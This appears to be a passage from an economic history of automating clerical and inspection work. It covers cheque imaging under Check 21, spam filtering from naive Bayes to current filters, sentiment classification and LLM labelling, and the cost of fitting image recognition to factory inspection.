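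The attacks of September 11, 2001 exposed the weakness of this system. With planes grounded, the value of cheques in transit rose to $47 billion, about eight times the normal level (Humphrey and Hunt, *Getting Rid of Paper*, 2012). Electronic payments continued as usual. The Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank and clears cheques for other banks, asked Congress to change the law.

The U.S. *Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act* (2003), known as Check 21, created the "substitute check", a paper print of both sides of the original with the same legal force. Banks still did not have to accept electronic images, but a bank in California could now send an image to New York, where someone would print it and deliver the print to the paying bank. Printing billions of these copies was wasteful, and paying banks no longer gained much by insisting on paper, so almost all of them came to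 accept the image itself. The number of substitute cheques rose from 117 million in June 2006 to 283 million in June 2008, then fell to almost none by the end of 2010.

As paper disappeared, the Federal Reserve closed the places that handled it.

| Date | Federal Reserve cheque-processing sites | Share of its cheques arriving as images |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 45 | none |
| June 2007 | 22 | 42% (2007 as a whole) |
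| September 2008 | 15 | 78% (July 2008) |
| March 2010 | 1 for paper, 1 for images | almost 99% |

The change happened faster than the Federal Reserve had planned. In June 2007 it expected to keep four full-service sites until at least mid-2011 and to cut about 1,740 of roughly 3,300 cheque-processing jobs (Federal Reserve, 2007). By November 2008 it had decided that it needed only one paper-processing site, in Cleveland, and in March 2010 it announced that it had finished the move (Federal Reserve, 2010).

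Falling cheque use, as well as Check 21, led the Federal Reserve to close cheque-processing sites. Its *Check Restructuring Initiative at the Reserve Banks* records that the first closures were announced in February 2003, eight months before the law passed, because Americans were writing fewer cheques. The number paid nationally fell from about 50 billion in 1995 to 37 billion in 2003 and 24.5 billion in 2009. This decline probably explains much of the early consolidation, but it cannot explain the end of paper handling. Between 2006 and 2010, paper cheques almost disappeared from the Federal Reserve, while the total number of cheques and images it handled fell by only about a fifth, from just over 10 billion to 8.4 billion.

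The savings took longer to appear. GAO's *Check 21 Act* (2008) found that the Federal Reserve's quarterly working hours on cheques fell from 2.6 million in late 2001 to 1.3 million in late 2007, but that its total costs had not clearly fallen. It was paying for closures and running two systems at once. The machines that printed substitute cheques cost about $200,000 each, and the Atlanta site had bought around a dozen. The cost of paper-sorting equipment was also spread over fewer cheques. Humphrey and Hunt calculate that handling a paper cheque cost 17.5 cents in late 2007, compared with 4.8 cents for an image.

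They get a clearer comparison from years with similar volumes. A paper cheque cost 9.6 cents in 2006 and an image cost 2.5 cents in 2010, a saving of about $600 million on the Federal Reserve's 8.4 billion items. They add $560 million for commercial banks, assuming the same saving per item, for a total of $1.16 billion in 2010. The estimate for commercial banks is less certain because these banks do not publish their costs.

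### Reading a cheque or doing without it

OCR and Check 21 reduced clerical work in different ways. OCR read cheque amounts automatically, but every amount still had to be read, so banks still had rejected cheques, reading errors and rooms of keyers. Check 21 made it unnecessary to carry paper between banks, so neither people nor robots had to load cheques onto planes.

A bank could buy OCR software on its own, but eliminating paper cheques required the cooperation of the other bank, and voluntary schemes had made slow progress. In the 1990s the Federal Reserve began offering to send the details of a cheque electronically, with the paper sometimes following a day later. By 2002 it presented only a quarter of its cheques this way. The technology to collect cheques as images dates from the early to mid-1990s, roughly a decade before the law made it worthwhile.

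A redesign can also move work to someone else. By 2008 some banks were offering shops scanners so they could deposit images of their cheques. This spared bank staff from removing staples, but shops had to feed in the cheques themselves.

Electronic payments go further by removing the need to read an amount at all. When an employer pays wages directly into a bank account, or a shopper uses a debit card, the amount is already a number in a computer. Humphrey and Hunt note that Japan and many European countries hardly use cheques, relying more on cash and, in Europe, on transfers between accounts. Their banks therefore had far fewer cheques to read.

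## Filtering spam and classifying sentiment, 1996 to 2026

Cabot Bank paid its keyers to read cheques, but hardly any employer paid people to delete junk email, because each recipient did it, a few seconds at a time. The spam filters that took over this chore are classifiers, like the programs that read digits. Their input is already text, so the difficulty is deciding what kind of message it is. Firms use similar software to judge whether a customer is pleased or angry, which is harder.

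By 1998 many email products let users write their own rules against junk, such as deleting any message with "free money" in the subject line. Most users were bad at writing these rules, which needed constant revision as the junk changed. In 1996 William Cohen had proposed a program that worked out rules from sorted examples, though not specifically for junk. Both kinds of rules usually gave only a yes or no. This was a serious drawback because losing a real message is much worse than seeing an advertisement, so a user might want to block only the messages that were almost certainly junk.

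### Multiplying the evidence

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), used a method that gives a probability instead. Their filter, called naive Bayes, starts from messages that people have already sorted into spam and real mail. It counts how often each word occurs in each pile, and combines the counts for a new message containing the words $w_1$ to $w_n$:

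$$P(\text{spam} \mid w_1,\dots,w_n) = \frac{P(\text{spam})\prod_i P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{spam})\prod_i P(w_i \mid \text{spam}) + P(\text{real})\prod_i P(w_i \mid \text{real})}$$

$P(\text{spam})$ is the share of all mail that is spam, $P(w_i \mid \text{spam})$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word $w_i$, and $\prod$ means that the shares for all the words are multiplied. The method is "naive" because multiplying the shares assumes that words occur independently within spam and within legitimate mail. In fact, "free" and "money" often appear together, so the filter counts one piece of evidence twice and gives probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1.

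Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a message contains three words with these invented frequencies.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of real mail containing it |
|---|---|---|
| free | 40% | 4% |
| click | 50% | 2% |
| tonight | 2% | 10% |

The two halves cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.50 \times 0.02}{0.40 \times 0.50 \times 0.02 + 0.04 \times 0.02 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.004}{0.00408} \approx 0.98$$

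"Free" and "click" are strong evidence of spam, while "tonight" is evidence against it. The full filter also multiplies in the probabilities for words missing from the message, but this example omits those probabilities.

### Where 99.9 per cent comes from

Whether to block a message that is 98% likely to be spam depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that the message is spam, and let losing a real message be $\lambda$ times as bad as letting one spam message through. Blocking the message has an expected cost of $(1-p)\lambda$, and delivering it has an expected cost of $p$. Blocking is the better choice when

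$$p > (1-p)\lambda, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If losing a real message is 999 times worse than letting spam through, the threshold is 999/1,000, or 99.9%, and the message in the example gets through. Replacing "tonight" with another word as suggestive of spam as "free" would raise the probability to 99.96%, and the filter would block the message.

Sahami and colleagues chose the 99.9% threshold. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) calculates the cost ratio this threshold implies and examines whether the filter was good enough to justify it.

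Sahami and colleagues tested their filter on 251 messages. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk. When they added about 35 telltale phrases and 20 other clues, such as whether the message came from a university, had an attachment or arrived at night, it caught 98.3% and blocked no real mail. But these messages came from saved folders, from which the users had already deleted many real messages they didn't need to keep. A fairer test used everything that one person received in a week. The filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked three of 177 real ones. One of the three was spam that someone had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...", and the other two were unimportant news stories. Sahami and colleagues concluded that the filter was ready for practical use.

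The filter looks worse when its errors are weighted by the cost ratio. Without a filter, the week's total is 45 units, one for each junk message. With the filter, the total is 3,006, made up of nine units for the junk that got through and $3 \times 999$ for the real messages it blocked. If losing a real message is only nine times worse than letting junk through, the total is 36, slightly better than having no filter. Androutsopoulos and colleagues found a similar pattern in their test on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 pieces of spam. At a ratio of 999, the filter was worth having only when it used exactly the right number of words and all of the training messages. They judged it unsafe if it deleted the messages it blocked.

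To reduce the harm from mistakes, they proposed that the filter return a blocked message to its sender with a request to resend it to a private address. The request would include a simple riddle, such as naming the capital of France, to defeat automatic replies. Email services mostly adopted a simpler remedy, the spam folder, where the recipient can still find a message filtered by mistake.

### Graham's fifteen words

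Programmers widely adopted Bayesian filtering after Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) described a version that was easy to build. Graham had first spent about six months writing rules to detect spam. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam and mistakenly blocked 1.2% of real mail, but each attempt to catch the last few per cent of spam blocked more real mail. Graham later told USENIX, a computing association, that Bayesian filtering was not a new idea and that his version was a variant that worked well.

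The variant gives each word its own spam probability. If a word occurs $b$ times in $B$ spam messages and $g$ times in $G$ real ones, the probability is roughly

$$\frac{b/B}{2g/G + b/B}$$

The factor of 2 deliberately favours real mail. A word that occurs 40 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 real ones scores 0.67, but would score 0.8 without the doubling. The filter then picks the fifteen words in the message whose scores are furthest from 0.5, combines their scores using the earlier formula, and blocks the message if the result is above 0.9. One spam message contained "madam", "promotion" and "republic", which each scored 0.99, but also innocent words such as "shortest" and "sorry". The message scored 0.9027, just above the threshold.

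Graham trained the filter on one person's mail, including the technical headers that record a message's route. It missed fewer than five spam messages in 1,000 and at first blocked no real ones. A few months later, *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reported that the filter had let through four of about 1,750 spam messages in a month. By then it had wrongly blocked five of about 7,740 real messages, or 0.06%, not counting a few that were hard to classify. One of the five was from a person in Egypt who wrote entirely in capitals. These figures are much better than those from 1998, but they come from one programmer's inbox. None of the spam contained the word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, so a message that included it was almost certain to get through.

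### How spammers respond

Spammers, unlike people writing cheques, change what they write to evade the software, and Graham expected them to. Misspelling a suspicious word works only briefly against a filter that keeps learning, because real correspondents don't use the misspelling, and it soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original word. Adding a block of innocent text can defeat a filter that weighs every word, but it has less effect on one that uses only the fifteen most telling words. Graham was more worried about a short, neutral note with a link, which contains almost no evidence for a filter to use. One of the four spam messages that got through that month was of this kind.

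Spammers can also test a message against a copy of the filter and revise it until it passes. By 2003 one company was offering to run customers' mailings through a popular filter. Graham proposed giving every user a different filter, so that getting past one would be little help in getting past another. Large providers filter mail for many users, which gives them more examples to learn from but gives spammers a single target. Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, reports that criminals can now buy software that automates this testing and rewriting.

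Other attackers exploit the reputation of a legitimate sender. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a fraudulent message that arrived as a genuine notification from Jira, a service that companies use to track work, and another that probably came from a hijacked business account. The second message was a short request to process a purchase order, with a harmful link inside an attached Word document. Because the email was ordinary business prose from an authenticated sender, its text and headers contained few signs of fraud.

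The evidence that AI has made spam harder to catch is mixed, even from a single company. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) reported a warning from the email security firm Proofpoint that AI-written fraud lacks the familiar signs. In December, Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026) described the reality as "much sloppier" than the hype. Spammers do use AI tools. Google sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime operation in June 2026, alleging that it used Google's own AI model, according to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026). But fluent prose helps spammers only against filters that depend on clumsy wording, and the large email providers check much more than a message's wording.

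### What providers run, and how well it works

Gmail's filters combine several models. Google added a large language model trained on spam, fraud and malicious software. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) reports that this model blocks 20% more spam and reviews 1,000 times more user reports a day. Another system, RETVec, turns text into numbers in a way that tolerates misspellings. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* reports that it detects 38% more spam and produces 19.4% fewer false positives. Gmail can also open attachments in an isolated virtual computer to see what they do. According to Google, Gmail holds back fewer than 0.05% of messages, the doubtful ones, for slower automated analysis before a person sees them.

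Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, fraud and malicious software, and Kumaran repeats this figure in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*. More precise rates are available for other filters.

| Filter | Who measured it | Unwanted mail caught | Real mail wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender, 2025 | Microsoft | 99.997% of malicious mail | 0.001% |
| Proofpoint | Proofpoint | 99.999% | under 1 in 30 million messages |
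| Nine commercial filters, May 2026 | Virus Bulletin | 99.4% to 99.99% of spam | 0 of 1,177 |
| Rspamd Premium, May 2026 | Virus Bulletin | 93% of spam | 2 of 1,177 |
| Rspamd, free version, May 2026 | Virus Bulletin | 68% of spam | 39 of 1,177 |
| Microsoft 365's basic filter, May 2026 | Virus Bulletin | 99.6% of spam | 5 of 376 |

The Microsoft Defender figures come from Campus Technology's *Email Security Transparency Dashboard Added to Office 365 Defender* (2025), and the Proofpoint figures come from Proofpoint itself. Virus Bulletin, the testing organisation for which Răileanu and Luca write, sent the same 99,011 emails to the commercial filters and Rspamd over 16 days.

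The independent tests support the high catch rates, including in a year when spammers were using AI. However, Răileanu and Luca do not separate AI-written messages from the rest. Most of their spam came from Project Honey Pot, which collects mail sent to trap addresses, so the test contains more mass mailings than targeted fraud. Virus Bulletin has long warned against reading too much into the percentages. Its *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) says that a filter with a 98% score will not necessarily catch 98% of a customer's spam, but that the scores can be used to compare filters in the same test.

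The tests reveal much less about how often filters block real mail. A filter that blocks none of 1,177 real messages could still have a true error rate of about 0.25%, or one in 400. Confirming Microsoft's rate of 0.001% would take about 300,000 real messages without a mistake. The basic Microsoft filter blocked five of 376, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.4% to 3%. Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026), which reports that test, used the filter only as a baseline for judging add-on products and warns against drawing general conclusions about it.

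Vendors' comparisons with each other are even less useful. Microsoft (2026) found that its filter missed 59% fewer serious threats than the best rival gateway it examined. Proofpoint put its own product behind other companies' filters, counted what they let through, and found 408 advanced threats a year for every 1,000 Microsoft users. Such a count includes only the threats that the company counting them can detect, and the two firms count different things.

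An extra filter has little spam left to catch. In Virus Bulletin's test, Microsoft's basic filter let through 108 of 25,610 spam messages. The two add-ons caught 107 and 99 of those, which raised the total catch rate by only 0.4 percentage points. In Microsoft's data, add-ons helped mainly with promotional mail, where they improved filtering by nearly 17%, compared with 0.28% for spam. Many people want some of their promotional mail, so Microsoft is adding a separate folder for it.

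### Eight seconds a day

Recipients handle most of a spam filter's mistakes by deleting the spam that gets through and checking the spam folder for legitimate messages. Graham noticed that as filters improve, people check the folder less often, so each wrongly blocked message is more likely to stay lost.

Companies employ some people to deal with the exceptions. When staff report a suspicious email, a security analyst may have to decide whether it is dangerous. Microsoft now sells an AI agent that sorts these reports, closes the false alarms and sends the confirmed threats to an analyst. It says analysts using the agent find 6.5 times more malicious alerts and that verdict accuracy improves by 77%, but it does not give the starting accuracy. Microsoft also uses AI to reduce its own manual review of emails that customers submit.

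Spam filters save a lot of work in total but very little per person. TechRepublic reports that Gmail handles over 15 billion unwanted messages a day for 1.8 billion users. At one second each, deleting them by hand would take about 4.2 million hours a day, or more than half a million people working eight-hour shifts. That is about eight seconds a day per user. Those half a million jobs never existed, so no employer could have cut them when the filters improved.

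People still depend on the filters. On 24 January 2026 a brief fault in one part of Gmail set off so many repeated requests that they overloaded the spam checks for nearly five hours. Google (2026) reports that it delivered affected messages with a warning that it had not scanned them. Google had no human workforce that could take over, unlike the Postal Service, which has one in Salt Lake City.

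### Film reviews and the limits of word counts

Spam filtering works partly because spammers want to sell something, and sales messages use distinctive words. Opinions are harder to classify by their vocabulary. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan tested whether the methods used to sort texts by topic could also sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones.

"Thumbs up? Sentiment Classification Using Machine Learning Techniques" (2002) used film reviews from an internet newsgroup and took their star ratings as the correct answers, so nothing had to be labelled by hand. It limited the number of reviews by any one author and removed the ratings from the text. From 2,053 reviews, it drew 700 positive and 700 negative ones at random, so that guessing would be right half the time.

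Researchers first asked two computer science students to list words that should reveal a reviewer's opinion. The lists looked sensible, with positive words like "dazzling" and "brilliant" and negative ones like "awful" and "boring". A program that counted these words was right 58% of the time with one list and 64% with the other, mainly because so many reviews contained none of them. The researchers then used word counts from the reviews to make a third list, which reached 69%. It included "still", which appears in sentences like "Still, though, it was worth seeing", and the question mark, which appears in "What was the director thinking?" The students could recognise an opinion but, like readers of handwriting, could not list the cues they relied on.

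Pang and colleagues then trained a naive Bayes classifier, a maximum entropy classifier and a support vector machine. Maximum entropy gives each word a weight for each category and adjusts all the weights together, without assuming that words are independent. A support vector machine represents each review as a point in a space with one dimension for each word, and finds the boundary with the widest gap between the positive and negative points.

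| What the classifier uses | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each word occurs | 78.7% | not tested | 72.8% |
| Whether each word occurs at all | 81.0% | 80.4% | 82.9% |
| Pairs of neighbouring words | 77.3% | 77.4% | 77.1% |
| Adjectives only | 77.0% | 77.7% | 75.1% |

The best result, 82.9%, was far better than the students' lists but below the 90% or more that such methods had achieved for some topics. Marking the words that followed "not" made almost no difference. Pang and colleagues identified a likely reason for the remaining errors, which they called "thwarted expectations". A reviewer says that the plot sounds great, the actors are first-rate and the film should be brilliant, and then adds that it "can't hold up". Most of the words are favourable, and a program that ignores their order is unlikely to detect that the last few reverse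 the rest.

Later systems took account of word order. In 2013 Richard Socher and colleagues at Stanford published the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, about 12,000 sentences from film reviews divided into more than 200,000 nested phrases. People rated each phrase separately, so a network could learn how the meaning of "good" changes inside "not very good". Their network classified 85.4% of sentences correctly as positive or negative, up from about 80% for earlier methods. From 2018, researchers used language models such as Google's BERT, which first learn to fill in missing words in huge amounts of ordinary text and then get a little more training, called fine-tuning, on labelled sentences. BERT reached about 95% on the same task.

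### Sarcasm, mixed opinions and disagreement

A score of 95% on film reviews does not carry over to a firm's own messages. The positive-or-negative test leaves out neutral sentences, while much of what customers write is neither praise nor complaint. The sentiment of a word also depends on the subject. "Unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but alarming when said of a car's steering. Graham's spam filter had the same weakness, since the word "Lisp" indicated legitimate mail for only a few people. A firm can retrain a model on its own messages, but someone has to label them first.

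Sarcasm is difficult because the evidence may be outside the text. Whether "Great service as always" is a compliment or a complaint depends on whether the customer's parcel arrived, so classifying it requires the delivery record, not a better model of English. Mixed opinions are difficult for a different reason. If a customer loves a phone's camera and hates its battery, a single label of "positive", "negative" or even "mixed" omits what the manufacturer needs to know. The usual solution is to label the opinion about each feature separately, but this creates more categories with fewer examples of each. Sahami and colleagues had this problem in 1998 when they divided junk mail into pornography and everything else. The share of junk they caught fell from 94% to 77%, partly because the filter had fewer examples of each kind to learn from.

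A firm that treats one person's labels as the truth may count a reasonable second opinion as an error. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), trained political science students labeled tweets and news articles for topic, political stance and similar qualities. Even with written instructions, two students gave the same answer 79% of the time on average.

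### General models as labellers

Gilardi and colleagues tested whether a general model could label documents without any examples to learn from. They gave 6,183 documents and the same instructions to ChatGPT and to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the label two students had agreed on.

ChatGPT's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than the online workers'. Each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of what a worker's cost. At those prices, labelling a million customer comments would cost at most $3,000 with ChatGPT and about $90,000 with online workers.

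ChatGPT's absolute accuracy was less impressive. On the simplest question, whether a text was relevant, it was right for 83% of tweets by members of Congress but only 59% of tweets from 2023 about social media moderation. The test was also easier than classifying a real stream of messages, because it left out texts on which the students disagreed. Two runs of the model with the randomness turned down gave the same label 97% of the time, compared with 56% for pairs of online workers, but this consistency is not a measure of accuracy because a model can repeat the same mistake.

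Most other early comparisons had similar results. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes one in which a similar model beat online workers on one of three tasks and matched them on the other two. In another, freely available models also did better than the workers. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2023) were more cautious, answering the question in their title, *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, with "Sometimes".

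All of these tests used models that are now several generations old, so their accuracy figures are out of date. The disagreement between the students still matters, because a more capable model can follow the instructions better but cannot make two people agree on what counts as hostile. Since 2023, firms have started using general models to sort live messages as well as to label research data. Microsoft's agent for reported emails, for example, uses a language model to assess each message.

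### Complaints, products and calls

A firm that receives many messages can use a classifier to pick out complaints and send them to the right team. How much reading this saves depends on how rare complaints are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are complaints, and the classifier is equally accurate on complaints and other messages. The accuracies below are close to the best results on film reviews in 2002 and 2018, and the other figures are invented.

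| Accuracy | Complaints found | Complaints missed | Other messages flagged | Messages the team must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 83 | 17 | 153 | 236 |
| 95% | 95 | 5 | 45 | 140 |

At 83% accuracy, most of the messages that reach the complaints team are not complaints. The system may still be useful, since the team reads 236 messages instead of 1,000, but 17 customers get no reply unless someone reads the rest. If the firm uses the classifier only to decide which messages to read first, a mistake delays a reply but does not prevent it. The spam folder reduces the harm from errors in the same way.

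Pang and colleagues suggested in 2002 that companies could use sentiment software to summarise survey answers and product reviews. Here nobody acts on a single message, and it is tempting to assume that the mistakes cancel out. They don't if one category is much larger than the other. In the example, the 83% classifier would report that 23.6% of messages were complaints when the true share was 10%. If complaints doubled to 20%, it would report 30.2%, a rise of only 6.6 points. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this:

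$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{reported share} - 0.17}{0.66}$$

The correction works only while the error rates stay the same, so someone has to keep checking a sample by hand, especially after a new product brings new vocabulary.

Software must turn a telephone call into text before scoring it, and it can make mistakes in both steps. Call centre supervisors have long listened to a few of each employee's calls, whereas software can score every call. In an invented example, 100 employees each answer 800 six-minute calls a month, and supervisors listen to five calls per employee. They hear 500 of the 80,000 calls, which takes 50 hours. Listening to every call would take 8,000 hours, or about 50 full-time staff, and no call centre of this size would hire that many people to do it. If software completely replaced the supervisors' listening, it would save only the 50 hours, which is less than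 a third of one full-time employee's month.

The larger change is that managers can see scores for every call instead of reviewing a small sample. If one in ten of an employee's calls goes badly, a sample of five will contain no bad calls 59% of the time, so a supervisor could easily miss the problem. Scoring every call will probably reveal the pattern, but it will also produce false alarms that someone ought to check before disciplining anyone. Researchers can also analyze more conversations than they could have paid people to read for tone. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of about three million customer-support chats by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, used a fine-tuned language model to measure customers' mood.

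## What it costs to fit image recognition to one firm's work, 2012 to 2026

The fine-tuning that improved sentiment software after 2018 was already common in image recognition. It became practical because of ImageNet, a public database of more than 14 million pictures in which people had labelled the objects. An annual contest used over a million of them, in 1,000 categories such as dog breeds and types of vehicle. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, won it with a convolutional network in the same family as LeNet-5 but with about a thousand times as many adjustable numbers. Entrants had five guesses per picture, and the Toronto network missed the right answer for about 15% of pictures, compared with 26% for the next-best team.

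Fine-tuning adapts a network trained on ImageNet to a firm's own task, such as inspecting castings. The network's early layers detect edges, corners and textures, which also appear in pictures of castings, so an engineer can reuse them. The engineer replaces the last layer, which scores the 1,000 ImageNet categories, including dog breeds, with one for the factory's own categories, such as "cracked" and "sound". The new layer starts with random numbers, while the rest of the network keeps the values from its ImageNet training. The engineer then trains the network on labelled pictures of castings, in small steps so that a few thousand examples refine the existing detectors instead of overwriting them.

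Firms rarely design their own neural networks. Thompson, Fleming and colleagues (2024), in *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems*, drew on 35 case studies of IBM's clients and found no new network designs in use. The clients paid to fit existing designs to their own work.

### Inspecting silicon sensors

An inspection system can miss a defect, or it can raise a false alarm, which means a person has to re-examine a good part. *A Novel Strategy for Improving Robustness in Computer Vision Manufacturing Defect Detection* (2023) argues that whether automatic inspection is worth the money generally depends on false alarms, because they determine how much manual work it saves. A low false-alarm rate is not enough, because a system that passed every part would raise no false alarms but would miss every defect.

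*Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) gives both rates for a system in use. CMS is a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The system divides each photograph of a sensor into 408 patches. It combines a classifier with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then redraws it. An autoencoder trained mostly on clean surfaces tends to redraw a scratch badly, so a large difference between the picture and the copy suggests a flaw. The system sends suspect photographs to an inspector.

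People labelled 5,030 photographs by hand to measure the system's mistakes. Based on the published figures, it missed roughly 2.54% of the flawed ones and raised false alarms on roughly 6.25% of the sound ones.

| | Sent to the inspector | Passed by the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed photographs | 460 | 12 | 472 |
| Sound photographs | 285 | 4,273 | 4,558 |
| Total | 745 | 4,285 | 5,030 |

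The inspector can therefore skip 85% of the photographs. Ten of the 12 misses were light scratches or small dust particles, and the other two were a new kind of flaw. Those 12 are 2.5% of the flawed photographs but 0.24% of all photographs, so a factory comparing suppliers has to check which rate each one quotes.

The laboratory gives up some of the saving by mixing a tenth of the photographs the software passed into the inspector's pile. It does this partly to catch misses and partly because an inspector who saw only suspect photographs would tend to agree with the software. The inspector then checks about 1,170 photographs, or 23% of the total.

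Tests on commercial electronics, which are more typical factory products than a detector for a physics experiment, show the same two kinds of error. The most accurate network in *SolderNet* (2022) judged about 91 of every 100 solder joints correctly, wrongly flagged five and missed four bad ones. The test contained more bad joints than a real production line does, so a factory should expect more false alarms and fewer misses.

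Performance can also improve after installation. The system in *DVQI* (2023) inspected 5.7 million electronic components with a false-alarm rate of 0.11%, down from 1.72% in its developers' internal figures. At the old rate, it would have raised about 98,000 false alarms instead of 6,300. The developers credit the improvement to people who kept correcting the system. Factories can add a second program to filter out false alarms, but *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) warns that an aggressive filter may also remove alarms for real defects.

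### The price of the last few points

The other way to reduce both kinds of mistake is to make the network more accurate, which gets expensive quickly. In many experiments, the error falls as a power of the number of training images, $D$:

$$\text{error} = k \times D^{-0.25}$$

Suppose the error is $k n^{-0.25}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled images and $k$ depends on the task. The exponent is only an illustration. Doubling the number of images cuts the error by 16%, and halving the error takes $2^{4} = 16$ times as many images. In this invented example, each labelled image costs 50 cents.

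| Error | Images needed | Cost of labelling |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1,000 | $500 |
| 4% | 16,000 | $8,000 |
| 2% | 256,000 | $128,000 |
| 1% | 4.1 million | $2 million |

Computing costs can rise just as steeply. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) reports that, in theory, computing must grow with at least the fourth power of performance, so each doubling of performance requires at least 16 times as much computing. It finds that computing grows even faster in real systems.

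Thompson and colleagues estimated an even less favourable exponent for data by fitting an equation to 48 published results and eight deployments by IBM's clients. For a fine-tuned network, the exponent was about 0.12, so halving the error takes about 280 times as many images, which is still expensive. For a network trained from scratch, it was 0.07, so halving the error takes about 20,000 times as many.

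In one example, a firm has 51,000 labelled images and wants 96.5% accuracy in a task with two categories. It needs another 149,000 images, which cost about $93,000 at 63 cents each, and about $9,600 of computing with the cheapest suitable network. By the same equation, halving the remaining 3.5% error would take about 56 million images, costing around $35 million. That figure is an extrapolation, because the equation is not based on any results above 95% accuracy. A firm could also start from a better network, which would lower the error before it bought any images.

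### Pricing 414 tasks

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues used this equation to estimate which visual tasks US firms would save money by automating. They searched by hand through nearly 20,000 task descriptions in O*NET, the US government's database of what workers in each occupation do. They found 414 tasks in non-farm businesses that image recognition might do, and called these "exposed". They left out tasks that require a new standard each time, such as checking how a costume looks under stage lights, and tasks that need much more than vision, such as flying an aircraft.

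To find out how accurate a system would have to be, they surveyed people online who said they knew the work. They mainly asked what error rate a worker could have before the employer gave the work to someone else. They averaged about nine answers per task. For 33 tasks they found nobody familiar with the work, so they used the average for the other tasks, which was 92% accuracy. They acknowledge that respondents may have only a vague idea of how many mistakes are acceptable.

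They then compared two costs over five years. The first is workers' pay and benefits for the part of their duties that the task represents. The second is the cost of a system as accurate as a barely acceptable worker, including labelled images, computing, yearly retraining and engineers. If the system is cheaper, the firm automates the whole task, and otherwise it does nothing.

The engineering cost is the same for every task: $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Both figures come from a single IBM project that forecast demand and did not involve images. Six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each account for about four-fifths of the cost of building the system, so a firm with its own capable staff might pay much less.

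Svanberg and colleagues found that firms would save money by automating tasks that account for 23% of the pay for exposed work. Summaries often misreport the 23% as a share of something else.

| What is counted | Exposed to image recognition | Worth automating by a single firm |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with at least one such task | 36% of all jobs | 8% of all jobs |
| Pay for such tasks | 1.6% of all pay | 0.4% of all pay |

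Before rounding, both rows give a ratio of about 23%, so they are easy to confuse. Of all jobs, 64% contain no exposed task to begin with and 92% contain none worth automating, whereas Stackpole, in *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?*, an article for MIT's business school, reports that costs could leave about three-quarters of jobs unchanged. The 23% is also not a share of the 414 tasks, because the same task can be worth automating in a large firm but not in a small one.

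Varying the assumptions one at a time changed the result fairly little. No single change in costs raised the 23% figure above 33%, and doubling the value of the system's work raised it only to 30%. Exposed work is spread so thinly across so many firms that costs have to fall by a large factor to make each additional share worth automating.

### From five bakers to 220

The bakery from the first section shows why a firm's size matters so much. Five bakers earning $48,000 each cost $240,000 a year, and checking ingredient quality makes up 6% of their duties, so automating it could save at most $14,400 annually. The 6% comes from O*NET's ratings of how important each task is, although Stackpole presents it as time spent. Bakers might rate the check as important even if it takes them only seconds.

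Minimum viable scale is the amount of work at which a system costs the same as the people it replaces. Below it, people are cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues discount future savings and costs by 5% a year, which makes the saving worth about $13,100 per baker over five years. Building and maintaining the system costs about $2.87 million over the same period. The minimum viable scale is therefore

$$\frac{\$2{,}870{,}000}{\$13{,}100} \approx 220 \text{ bakers}$$

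before the firm has bought any images or computing. An industrial bakery with 500 bakers would save about $6.5 million, enough to cover the engineering and leave $3.7 million for everything else.

Svanberg and colleagues calculate that even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

A small bakery could instead buy the service from a supplier that spreads the cost over many customers. If 1,000 bakeries with five bakers each shared one system, the engineering would cost each bakery about $2,900 over five years, compared with a saving of about $65,000. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that sharing could make it worthwhile to automate tasks that account for up to 88% of the pay for exposed tasks. That estimate assumes that one system does every instance of a task in the entire US economy, although Brookings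 describes it as the result of serving whole industries. Most of the gain still comes from serving a single industry group.

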